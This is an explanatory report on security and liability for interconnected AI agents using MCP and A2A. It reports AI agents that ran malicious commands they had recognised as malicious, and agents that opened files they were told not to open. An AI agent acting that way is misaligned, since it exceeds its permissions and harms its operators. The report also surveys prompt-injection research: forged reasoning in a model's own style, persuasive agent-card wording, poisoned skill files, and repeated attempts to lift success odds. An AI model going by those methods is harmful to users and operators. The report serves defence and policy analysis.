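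To separate these explanations, researchers would need to have a person send the bare command and a peer send the manipulative version. A follow-up test by Lupinacci and colleagues suggests that the wording matters. They gave three of the models a tool meant only for testing network connections and attached the malicious command to the address. All three models ran the command when it came from a user or a document. When it came from a peer, the called agent extracted only the address, which made the peer the least dangerous source in that test. The researchers attribute this to the absence of manipulative text. The peer's attack worked on all three models when they had a more flexible tool with an option for running other programs.

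Five models ran the user's command even though they had recognised it as malicious. Lupinacci and colleagues call this pattern "capability implies permission", meaning that models treat having a tool as permission to use it. This explanation fits the called agent's behaviour at least as well as special trust in other agents does.

When a supplier's agent obeys a compromised customer, the remedy depends on why it obeyed. If it obeyed because of its job description, the developer can rewrite the description and limit the agent's tools. If it obeyed because models have learned to trust other AI systems, the models' makers would have to change the training.

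### Small trials on A2A

In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (October 2026), Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues tried similar attacks on agents connected through A2A. A root agent passed requests to specialised agents, one of which held a secret key while another could read files. The researchers ran each attack five times, using a small Llama 3 model that was about two years old.

An order to ignore confidentiality and reveal the key failed in all five runs. The file agent had instructions not to open sensitive files, but it opened a file of private settings in two of five runs. When the request included a false assurance that the file was safe, the agent opened it in all five. With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance.

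In these trials, the root agent passed on what the researchers asked for, so they test whether a request still works when another agent relays it. They don't compare how readily an agent follows a peer with how readily it follows a user. In a separate group conversation, where messages from a person and from other agents looked alike, an agent revealed its secret in one case and the two other agents did not repeat it. This is weak evidence that one agent's lapse need not spread to the rest.

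### What steers a caller

Another agent can influence a caller while the caller is still choosing which agent to call. Qiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model a set of agent cards and 106 requests to book flights. They had copied a ticketing agent's card and changed its wording. When one card repeated its description three times, the models chose it in 89.6% of cases on average. When one description had a more positive tone, they chose it about 98% of the time. They also preferred a short name to a version three times as long in 96.7% of cases.

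None of these changes added an instruction, so a model that perfectly separated instructions from information would have treated the cheerful description as information and might still have chosen that agent. That ability would therefore be of limited help to a caller, because its judgement can go wrong on information alone. However, the two ticketing agents offered the same service, so the models had little except the wording to go on. The trials don't establish that a model would pick a worse supplier because it had a better description.

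When outside text contains an instruction, the caller's own instructions can greatly affect whether the agent follows it. Qiao and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page containing a hidden command, and repeated each test 50 times. Without any safeguard, the agent followed the command in 90% of runs. Telling it what not to do didn't help, and it followed the command in every run. When the researchers also told it exactly how to respond to such text, the rate fell to 4%. A developer can make that change in a few minutes, but the test used a fixed attack that wasn't adapted to get around the new wording.

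### When outside text sounds familiar

Ye and colleagues, who found that a text's style outweighs its label inside a model, also tested how this affects agents' behaviour. They asked an agent to summarise a web page while it had access to a file of secrets. The page contained a fake user command to upload the file. The attack succeeded in at most 2 of 100 attempts on every model but one, where it succeeded in 26.

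The researchers then added forged reasoning to the page, written in the style of the model's own reasoning. This raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on every model. In tests with harmful requests, the plausibility of the reasoning made little difference, as absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. Removing the style but keeping the argument lowered the success rate from 61% to 10%.

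Ye and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways a model can resist a planted command. It may detect that the text came from a web page and so has no authority, or it may recognise a type of attack from its training. Only the first should work against attacks that look new, so the jump from 2% to more than half suggests that these models mostly relied on recognising familiar attacks. In a further 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where measurements inside the model showed the least confusion about the text's source to 70% where they showed the most.

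This could cause problems when agents that call each other run on the same model. If the purchasing company and the supplier both use it, the supplier's agent may naturally write in the style of the purchasing agent's own reasoning. The purchasing agent might then trust those replies more than it should, even if the supplier is honest. The experiments used text planted in web pages and chat messages, so the effect for replies from agents remains a hypothesis.

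### Have newer models improved?

Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Lupinacci and colleagues' sample included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Newer models resist familiar attacks better. Peters-Gill and colleagues' attacks on unprotected agents often worked against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026, found better resistance to direct prompt injection, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Direct injection comes in the user's message, so this result is more relevant to a called agent that receives hostile requests than to a caller that reads hostile replies.

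Progress against unfamiliar attacks is less certain. Ye and colleagues tried their forged reasoning on a standard set of 313 harmful requests. The older o4-mini and OpenAI's two open models complied with more than 80% of them, while the three GPT-5 models complied with between 17% and 52%. That is a real improvement, but the GPT-5 models had complied with at most 4% of the requests under a standard attack. Ye and colleagues also cite other research in which human testers bypassed the safeguards of nearly every model they tried, including models with almost perfect scores on safety benchmarks.

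A score of zero on a fixed set of attacks therefore shows that the model resisted those attacks, but is only weak evidence that it would resist a new one. It also doesn't establish whether a current model still trusts a peer's request more than a user's. Testing that would require repeating Lupinacci and colleagues' comparison on current models, with the same wording and job description in each condition.

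### An attacker who can try again

Suppose an attack on the supplier's agent works in 1% of attempts. This sounds safe, but an attacker may be able to repeat the request. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chance of the next, then the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 1%, a hundred attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

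| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a model is ten times more resistant, an attacker needs roughly ten times as many requests for the same chance of success. This delay helps if requests are slow or expensive, but software can send a thousand of them cheaply.

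Qiao and colleagues saw something similar in their A2A trials. The request for the secret key failed in all five single attempts but worked in three of five runs when they repeated it up to 15 times. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 6% each would produce that result, and five single attempts would still all fail nearly three times out of four. The two results are therefore compatible, and someone who saw only the first might have thought the agent safe. If the repeats took place within one conversation, however, they were not independent, because earlier messages could have influenced later answers.

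If attempts are not independent, the formula can overestimate or underestimate the attacker's chances. An average success rate of 1% might mean that the attack always works on one agent in a hundred and never on the others. Repeating it against the same agent would then achieve nothing, though an attacker could still try different companies until it found a vulnerable agent. An attacker who studies each refusal and changes the wording will do better than the formula predicts. If models resist by recognising attacks they have met before, as Ye and colleagues argue, one new wording may be as effective as many repeats of an old one.

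Lupinacci and colleagues called a model vulnerable if it failed once in up to 18 runs. By the formula, a model that obeyed only 10% of the time would have about an 85% chance of failing that test if the runs were independent. Their headline figure of 100% is therefore a reasonable guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve, but a poor estimate of how often a model obeys a single request.

An attacker's chance to retry also depends on whether it is the caller or the called agent. A hostile caller can keep calling until the called agent's operator limits or blocks it, which the operator can do by counting requests from each caller and acting after several suspicious ones. A hostile supplier has to wait for a customer's agent to contact it, but A2A then lets it ask further questions within the task, and each question is another attempt. It can also try the same text on every customer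 that calls. Counting attempts is less useful to a caller that reads quotes from fifty new suppliers, because it faces up to fifty separate attackers and each may need only one attempt.

Better models lower the chance that each attack succeeds, and limits on requests lower the number of attempts, but neither reduces what an attacker gains from a single success. OpenAI therefore also designs ChatGPT to limit the damage a compromised agent can do. It does this by looking for places where outside text could lead to a dangerous action, such as sending information to a third party.

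## Whether developers carry out the duties left to them

OpenAI can limit what a compromised ChatGPT agent does because it controls both the model and the software around it. MCP and A2A leave much of this work to thousands of separate developers. That approach is defensible only if those developers can do the work and mostly do it.

There is more evidence about the called side than about calling agents. Anyone can connect to a public server and check whether it requires a credential, so researchers have scanned these servers several times. Calling agents can't be scanned this way because they don't accept connections from strangers, and there is no good count of how many check tool descriptions for changes or ask the user before acting.

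### How many MCP servers let anyone in?

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found servers through search engines for internet-connected machines and confirmed each one by starting an MCP exchange with it. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, drew on eleven sources, including software registries and public records of web certificates. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, sampled two MCP directories. The largest count comes from *Ads for Agents*, a study of advertising in which Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) contacted 332,130 server addresses. The table leaves out about 71,000 of those because they were neither open nor behind a login.

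| Scan | Date | Servers counted | Open without a credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sohail | June 2025 | 76 | 7 (9%) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 | 3,233 (41%) |
| Padilla | 21 July 2026 | 464 | 106 (23%) |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | 12 November 2026 | 261,087 | 101,363 (39%) |

In both large scans, roughly two in five servers were open. Padilla's headline figure is much higher, at 91.8% of 414 servers, but it counts servers without OAuth. Many of those may use a fixed token or key instead, as 29% of Zhou and colleagues' servers did. Padilla also left out servers that rejected the first test messages, which probably removed some of the best protected.

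Pouryousef and colleagues called tools that appeared only to read data, to test whether open servers run the tools they list. About 90% of the servers they tried returned at least one usable result.

Some servers ought to be open, such as one that offers public documentation. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations. One was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could look up more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Padilla found 687 tools that were advertised as able to run commands on the server's computer and required no credential.

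Padilla blames defaults more than careless developers. MCP servers originally ran on the user's computer, where the operating system kept strangers out, and the usual starter template still produces a network server with no login. Sohail's results fit this explanation. The hosting company Smithery puts a login in front of the servers it runs. In the sample, 53 of 56 Smithery servers required a login, compared with 10 of 20 elsewhere. The sample is small, and careful developers may be more likely to choose Smithery.

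### Flaws behind the login

Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. The most common flaws involved automatic registration. Many servers let anyone register a client with any return address, which the attack on the file-store proxy relied on.

These 119 servers are not typical of the 2,428 that used OAuth, because the researchers could test only servers that allowed automatic registration and had to drop 316 with strict company access controls. The result shows that a login doesn't guarantee security, but not that every OAuth server is flawed.

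A server also has to limit what each caller may do after logging in. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, analysed the code of 6,137 MCP servers and ran some of them to confirm the results. Of these servers, 46.4% either lacked authorization or reused one approval for later calls, whoever made them. If the supplier ran such a server, one customer's approval could cover a rival's request.

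This is less dangerous on a personal computer where a single application uses the server. In a separate check, which gives a better idea of how often the problem is serious, 8 of 87 popular MCP projects had authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely. Neither figure measures how narrow the permissions are, and there is no good count of servers that limit permissions to a particular task.

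### What callers get from the other side

Few studies have measured whether developers carry out the duties that protect a caller, but there is some data on advertising. An operator who earns a commission has a reason to influence the calling agent's choice, and MCP has no standard field for marking an item as paid, so labelling is left to operators. Pouryousef and colleagues found evidence of ads on 0.57% of open servers. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads they collected carried an explicit sponsored label, and about two thirds of the links hid their destination.

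Logins protect the called side, but they also stop a prospective caller from reading the tool descriptions before signing up. Sohail could scan only seven servers for poisoned descriptions, because nearly all the others required a credential. None of the seven had any, but seven is too small a sample to be reassuring.

### Public agent cards

A2A is much harder to find on the public internet. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports a check of 36.1 million domains that found 310 valid agent cards, or about one for every 116,000. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) reports a check of 22,341 web hosts from a catalogue of companies that offer software interfaces, in which 65 providers served a card in July.

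Lane judged that only 10 of the 65 cards fully matched the specification and that 41 had serious structural errors. That may be too harsh, because one of the errors Lane lists is a field called "supportedInterfaces", which Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list as mandatory in A2A version 1.0. Some of the failing cards may therefore follow the current version. Lane also found cards that lead to MCP servers, so a card is weak evidence that an agent uses A2A.

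Both counts miss cards that companies share privately, and the larger scan probably missed cards on subdomains. The counts are also little evidence of how often agents at different organisations call each other. Lotfi and colleagues cite a Linux Foundation announcement that A2A had passed 150 organisations and was in production use. That total doesn't show how many of them give outside agents access, and there is no good public count of those that do.

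No good count of signed cards exists either. *Your Agent Card is Naked* (Pico, 2026), a vendor's blog post from May, asserts that every card in production is unsigned. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had 310 cards they could check, but they did not report how many were signed.

Two reviewers examined the cards' contents and labelled 27 cards suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card included text telling other agents that its cryptocurrency agent "should be the top recommendation". The researchers then asked nine language models to screen the cards. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 harmless ones, so more than a third of its warnings were false. Some other models flagged almost half of the harmless cards. Developers can therefore screen cards before an agent reads them if they choose the model carefully and have someone to review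 its warnings.

### Two gap analyses

*Delegation Without Trust*, dated 31 August 2026, examines what stops a fully hijacked agent from exceeding the authority it was given. It assesses the toolkit LangGraph by running it with a scripted agent in place of a model, the toolkits CrewAI and AutoGen by inspecting their code, and MCP by reading the text of its July revision. By default, the three toolkits had none of the eight controls the paper checks for, such as narrowing authority at each hop, revoking it or keeping an audit trail. MCP partly provided some of them.

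This is good evidence about what developers start with, but not about what they add before deploying an agent. The analysis doesn't cover A2A. Its ratings of MCP need some caution, because two of its tables are inconsistent on key rotation, revocation and audit, and the authors sell a product that fills the gaps they describe.

The same paper presents a program that checks each action against what the agent was delegated. It took about 160 lines of code and needed less than three millionths of a second per decision. In simulations, a compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when it held an unrestricted credential. This reduction follows almost automatically from the design, since each grant covered only the sub-agent's task. The program's speed is more informative, because it suggests that slowness is not the reason developers skip such checks.

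*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, June 2026) examined whether agents can use existing protocols to make decisions as a group. None of the five protocols it assessed, including MCP and A2A, provided for voting, recording dissent or escalating a decision to a person.

Most of these functions have little to do with one agent calling another. A purchasing agent, for example, doesn't need a vote to buy pumps. Escalation and audit do matter. A2A has an optional extension that helps operators trace a task across systems, but no tamper-evident log. Kang and Diponegoro don't count MCP's elicitation as escalation, because it has no rule for sending risky decisions to a person. That standard is strict, since a server can still use elicitation to ask for confirmation. They note that A2A's extension system could support all the missing functions, but that nobody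 had proposed such an extension. Their analysis covers what the protocols define, so a company may well have built its own approval process on top.

### Eleven agents and their skill files

Some agents load skill files, which are packages of instructions and code that a user installs to teach the agent a task. These files are unrelated to the skills on an A2A agent card. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested 11 open-source agents, eight of which had more than 10,000 stars on GitHub.

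The researchers wrote skill files containing a unique marker. They counted a flaw only if the marker reached a sensitive operation, such as running a command, and they could confirm a harmful effect. They found 104 flaws. In one case, a user only asked the agent OpenClaw to use a skill, and OpenClaw ran a command that the skill's author had chosen.

When Wang and colleagues put the same text directly into the user's prompt, only 33 of the 104 attacks still worked, so the way the text arrived mattered a great deal. OpenClaw instructs the model to read and follow the matching skill file, which gives a stranger's text authority even though the agent's developer never checked that it deserved it.

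They also ran 2,963 trials with 633 real skill files, and 25.1% of the trials used the same risky routes through the software. A harmless skill may also need to run a command, so these trials were not necessarily attacks. The researchers turned 15 of the skill files into working attacks with small edits.

No agent called another in these tests, so the rates don't carry over to A2A. A user installs a skill file deliberately and it stays in place, whereas a called agent's reply arrives once, usually as a tool's output. The study is more useful as evidence about developers. Eight of the 11 agents had approval controls that could have stopped outside text from causing a dangerous action, but Wang and colleagues found gaps in what those controls covered and how the software enforced them.

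### Could developers have followed the guidance?

The specifications may be partly to blame. Because MCP bans token forwarding, a server needs a separate token for the next service. But MCP doesn't provide a standard way to pass a narrower version of the user's authority to that service, so each developer has to work out how to connect the two authorizations.

Many developers get a separate authorization when their server calls another service. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 did so by acting as the other service's OAuth client. But this is easy to get wrong, and some servers sent the first client's return address through the second authorization without protecting it, so an attacker could change the address and receive the authorization code.

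The July 2026 revision kept the ban and the separate token but did not close this gap. *Delegation Without Trust* found that the new text still has no way to narrow authority at each hop or to record delegation from agent to agent.

The advice has also changed quickly. MCP had no authentication requirements for remote servers when it came out in November 2024. The March 2025 version recommended automatic registration, the November 2025 version kept it mainly as a fallback, and the July 2026 revision deprecated it. Developers who followed the advice in spring 2025 built this feature, and Zhou and colleagues found flaws in it on 96.6% of the servers they tested. They suggest that the pace of change may help explain why security is so uneven.

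These difficulties excuse some failures better than others. Connecting two authorizations securely is hard, and developers could reasonably have expected more help with it. But the company that left its customer records open had failed to take the simple step of requiring a credential for its database.

### Flexible rules and secure defaults

*Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) counts 275 rules in the June 2025 version of MCP, of which 59 are absolute requirements for everyone, 78 are binding in particular circumstances, and 138 are weaker. Yang and colleagues consider this a deliberate choice in favour of compatibility. The case for leaving so much optional is that agents differ. For example, a server whose tools never change doesn't need a system for announcing changes, but a strict rule would make its developer build one.

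Flexibility probably helped MCP spread, because a developer could publish a simple server without implementing the whole specification. But it can't be the only reason, because A2A also leaves a lot to developers and its public presence is tiny by comparison.

Developers may not know which protections they have. Yang and colleagues examined MCP's ten official software kits and flagged 1,270 cases in which a kit appeared not to implement a rule, though about 14% were probably false alarms. For instance, the Python kit did not announce changes to a server's tools, as the TypeScript kit does. This omission mainly affects callers of honest servers. The researchers' software rated all but five of the cases as exploitable, which seems too many, but MCP's maintainers acknowledged 20 of the 26 cases that the researchers reported.

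Optional rules can still have secure defaults. Padilla recommends that the kits turn on OAuth for every network server unless the developer explicitly turns it off. The operator of a public documentation server could still turn it off with one setting, while someone who published a customer database by accident would be protected. This default would help only the called side. A caller needs defaults in its own software, such as asking for approval again when a tool's description changes, because a malicious server can require a login and still send back hostile text.

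## Who answers for the loss when a chain of agents fails

If a company leaves its MCP server open and a stranger copies the customer records, the company has neglected a technical duty. Whether it must also pay for the damage is a legal question, and the technical duty and the legal liability can fall on different parties. For example, a supplier may be the only one able to stop its agent from booking an unwanted truck, while its contract makes the customer pay for freight.

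Three rules could settle who bears such a loss. The company that operates an agent could answer for whatever the agent does. The loss could instead fall on the party best placed to prevent it, which might be the operator, the agent's developer or another company in the chain. Or the parties could agree in advance, by contract, who bears it.

### A chatbot's wrong answer

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) supports part of the operator rule. In that case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer who had relied on its chatbot.

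Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on Air Canada's website replied that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The reply also linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought the flights and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the reduction.

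Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The decision of 14 February 2024 awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between the fares paid and the bereavement fares, plus 161.14 dollars in interest and fees.

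This doesn't make a company liable for every mistake its software makes. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, and Rivers took the test from *Queen v. Cognos*, a 1993 Supreme Court of Canada decision. The customer has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence, but Rivers gave little guidance on how much testing is enough.

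### How far Moffatt reaches

The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind the courts. Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision. In a message to a private-law discussion list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in a commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed automated tools. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers had no reason to consider whether a language model's unpredictability should matter.

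The facts were also much simpler than in a chain of agents, because a person relied on a statement from a company's own website. In the pump example, the purchasing company relies on a quote that its agent received from the supplier's agent, which may have copied the delivery date from the carrier's agent.

Rivers thought it reasonable for Moffatt to trust the chatbot, since a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. A business might find it harder to prove that its reliance was reasonable, especially if its developers had read the A2A Project's warning to treat everything from an outside agent as untrusted. A claim for misrepresentation may not fit the freight booking at all, because the booking is an act, not a statement.

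The rejection of Air Canada's main argument should carry over to chains of agents. A supplier whose agent quotes a false delivery date is unlikely to escape liability just because software wrote the quote.

### Charging whoever could have prevented it

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) consider an agent that operates a user's account on a platform, such as a shopping site, after an independent body has certified the agent as safe. They propose that responsibility should fall on whoever is best positioned to prevent, monitor or control the risk.

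| Party | Examples of what it would answer for |
|---|---|
| Agent provider | Acting beyond the user's authorization, unsafe automation under its control, missing logs |
| Platform | Arbitrarily excluding certified agents, careless authentication |
| Account holder | Intentionally authorizing a malicious agent, giving fraudulent instructions, knowingly overriding required warnings |
| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt review, failing to update standards after known risks |

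This allocation favors the user much more than the operator rule does. Everything assigned to the account holder involves some intention or knowledge, so if a company honestly used a certified purchasing agent, the provider would probably pay for the agent's mistake instead of the company. Zhang and Xu suggest that providers of high-risk agents carry insurance or post a bond, which would help ensure they could pay.

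Liability encourages precautions, so there is little point in imposing it on someone who can't take them. But several parties could often have prevented the same loss. If planted text leads the purchasing agent to order pumps nobody wants, the agent's developer could have isolated outside text, the company could have set a lower spending limit, and the supplier could have phoned to check. To decide who was best placed to prevent the loss, a court would need to compare the cost of each precaution, using evidence about systems that A2A lets companies keep hidden.

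Zhang and Xu accept that their economic model does not derive a unique liability rule, so the table is only a proposal. It covers one user, one agent and one platform, and would have to be extended to divide a loss among a purchasing company, a supplier and a carrier.

### What contracts can settle

The supplier and the carrier can avoid much of this argument by agreeing who pays when a truck goes unused. They might set a cancellation fee, cap each side's losses or make a booking binding only after a person confirms it.

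Air Canada also tried to rely on contract terms in its tariff, but it described them to the tribunal without producing the text, so Rivers found that it had not proved a contractual defence. The decision leaves open whether a suitable term would have protected the airline. Kelvin Low, replying to Hedley on the discussion list, wondered whether the terms would have been enforceable against a consumer in Canada. Two businesses would probably have more freedom to divide the risk between them.

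Agents that find each other through public agent cards may have no contract. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* notes that agents' descriptions of their skills are not binding, and argues that MCP and A2A leave the terms of delegation for others to define. Where a contract does exist, it generally binds only the parties to it. The purchasing company has no agreement with the carrier, so even a carefully written contract between the carrier and the supplier may not help the company if the truck fails to arrive.

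### Signed purchase mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google created, gives the parties better evidence of what a buyer authorized. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of signed record. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them.

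If a person is present, that person sees the final purchase and signs it. Otherwise the process has more steps:

1. The user signs a set of limits, which include the agent's public key so that no other agent can use them.
2. The agent puts together a purchase and signs it with its own key.
3. The merchant checks, using ordinary software and not a language model, that the purchase is within the limits.
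4. The payment companies make a similar check on the payment.
5. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

In a dispute, an investigator can recompute the codes that link these records to check that the user's approval, the basket and the payment belong together. For example, if the purchasing company had signed a limit of two hundred pumps and the supplier accepted an order for two thousand, the records would show that the supplier skipped a compulsory check. That would be strong evidence against the supplier.

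AP2 supplies evidence but does not specify who pays. Its first version listed the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the payment network as parties that might be accountable, and its stated aim was to help payment networks establish liability principles. PayPal describes accountability under AP2 as tied to real-world entities such as the user, merchant or card issuer, not to the agent. Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, a secondary account, reports that the first version also included an illustrative liability table that separated wrong purchases the user had approved from those the user had not. Version 0.2 leaves the details of dispute resolution out of scope.

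It also does not cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another. The supplier could sign a separate mandate for its own freight purchase, but AP2 does not define how to link that mandate to the customer's original request.

There is little experience to go on. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, has taken over AP2 from Google. In July, Lumar (2026), which makes software that checks websites, listed AP2 as being in early pilots, with no verified production deployment by a third party.

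### A signed obligation for every link

A mandate can be valid even when the agent buys the wrong thing. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a 100-watt laptop charger and sets a limit of $60. The agent orders a 65-watt model for $45 from an approved shop, which delivers what the agent ordered. The payment was authorized and the shop did nothing wrong. Card disputes are designed mainly for failures by the seller, so they offer the user no obvious remedy.

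RAILS is a proposed clearing system. Before a payment becomes final, it determines whether an agent did what it agreed to do. The parties first sign an obligation that sets out the task, any forbidden actions, the tests for success and the minimum quality of evidence. Afterwards, several checkers compare the evidence with the obligation. The system then issues a decision that names who was at fault and estimates the loss, and the parties have a period in which to appeal.

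When an agent delegates part of its task, it signs a new obligation with the agent that receives the work. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan describe a logistics agent that may book freight up to a fee limit. It delegates to a broker's agent, which delegates to a carrier's agent, and the carrier's agent commits to a port slot that exceeds the limit. If the broker's obligation with the carrier included the limit, the carrier broke its agreement. Otherwise, the fault lies with the broker for leaving the limit out.

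This is more useful for liability than a signed delegation record alone, because it preserves what each party promised as well as who asked whom. But it works only if the obligation matches the original request. If the purchasing agent misreads a manager's request for a quote and signs an obligation to buy, every later check may still pass. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan say their guarantee does not cover such misreadings. They also leave assigning fault along a chain to future work, even though the linked obligations are meant to support it. They accept that the legal weight of a RAILS decision depends on the jurisdiction.

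The tests of RAILS used 180 synthetic cases. When the only evidence was an agent's own report that it had finished the job, nine language models acting as judges approved between 0% and 96.7% of the defective work. RAILS approved none of it, because its rules place such reports below the required quality of evidence. In another group of cases, only an informal, unsigned note revealed the defect, and RAILS declined to reach a decision. Declining avoids a bad payment, but it doesn't settle who should bear a loss that has already happened.

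### Dividing responsibility by formula

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) proposes dividing responsibility by how much authority each agent delegates. The delegation degree, α, ranges from 0, where the receiving agent can only make recommendations, to 1, where it acts without review.

Suppose the purchasing agent delegates to the supplier's agent with a degree of 0.8, and the supplier's agent delegates to the carrier's agent with a degree of 0.5. Each agent's weight is the authority that reached it, less the part it passed on:

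| Agent | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent (originator) | 1 − 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Supplier's agent | 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) | 0.4 |
| Carrier's agent | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.4 |

Sun defines weights only for the agents that receive delegated work, and states that these always add up to one. That is a mistake. Here they add up to 0.8, and in general they add up to the first delegation degree:

α₁(1 − α₂) + α₁α₂ = α₁.

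The same cancellation works in longer chains. Sun's proof uses it too, but then gives the total as 1 instead of α₁. The total is 1 only if it includes the originator's share, 1 − α₁, or if that share is zero because the originator delegated everything. If α₁ is 0.8, using the published version to divide a $1,000 loss would leave $200 unassigned.

Sun also gives an upper limit on any one agent's weight. With two agents and a highest degree of 0.8, the limit is 1 − 0.2², or 0.96. The limit holds, but it is far above the actual weights of 0.4, so it is little help in determining who was responsible.

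Even with the sum corrected, the weights are not a legal rule, because they measure how much authority moved along the chain, not who was careless, what anyone promised or what caused the loss. The purchasing agent, the supplier's agent and the carrier's agent would get the same weights whichever of them made the mistake. Companies could also reduce their share by reporting different degrees, and A2A has no field for recording a degree. An agent has no money of its own, so the law would still have to connect each weight to a person or company. Sun claims only that the method is a prerequisite for liability frameworks, and has not yet reported any experiments.

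### One wrong booking, three causes

Suppose a wrong freight booking costs $1,000. That amount is either the carrier's cancellation fee for an unused truck or what the purchasing company paid a crew to wait for a truck that came on the wrong day. The table applies each rule to three possible causes.

| What went wrong | Operator answers for its agent | Best-placed party pays | Contract terms apply |
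|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's agent treated a request for a quote as a firm order | Supplier | Supplier, which could have required confirmation | Supplier, unless the customer had agreed to cover freight |
| Planted text led the purchasing agent to confirm an order nobody wanted | Purchasing company | Possibly the developer of the purchasing agent | Depends on the company's terms with the supplier and the developer |
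| The carrier's agent booked Friday but confirmed Thursday, and the supplier's agent passed this on | Supplier for its quote, carrier for its confirmation | Carrier | Supplier owes the customer what it promised, and recovers what the carrier's terms allow |

Sun's weights would divide the bill the same way every time, with $200 for the purchasing company and $400 each for the supplier and the carrier. That would be hard to defend when the supplier's agent booked a truck in response to a quote request. The purchasing company did nothing wrong, and the carrier received a genuine booking from a customer with an account.

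The operator and best-placed rules give the same result in that case, and only a special agreement would change it. Their results differ most when the loss comes from planted text. Under the operator rule, the purchasing company bears the loss because its agent confirmed the order. Under Zhang and Xu's allocation, the agent's provider would probably bear the loss if it had failed to protect the agent against hostile text, though the company's contract with the provider might exclude the claim. If the company had built the agent itself from an open-source toolkit, it would be both operator and provider, and the two results would differ much less.

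In the case of the wrong delivery day, the supplier may have to pay for an error it could not detect. Its agent received a confirmation from a genuine carrier and could not see which day the carrier had actually booked. Under the reasoning in Moffatt, the purchasing company would also have to show that the supplier had been careless, and copying a carrier's confirmation may not be careless. The company would not have to show carelessness if the supplier had guaranteed the date in the contract.

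The operator rule has a practical advantage for whoever suffers the loss. The purchasing company knows which supplier it dealt with, but it may not know that the carrier exists, and it can't inspect either company's agent. The best-placed rule requires evidence that the purchasing company is unlikely to have at the start. It would therefore make sense to let it claim from the supplier first, and then let the supplier recover the money from the carrier using their contract and any signed records they kept. The supplier would then have a reason to choose reliable carriers and negotiate good terms with them, although it would still lose money if the carrier's liability was capped or the carrier could not pay.
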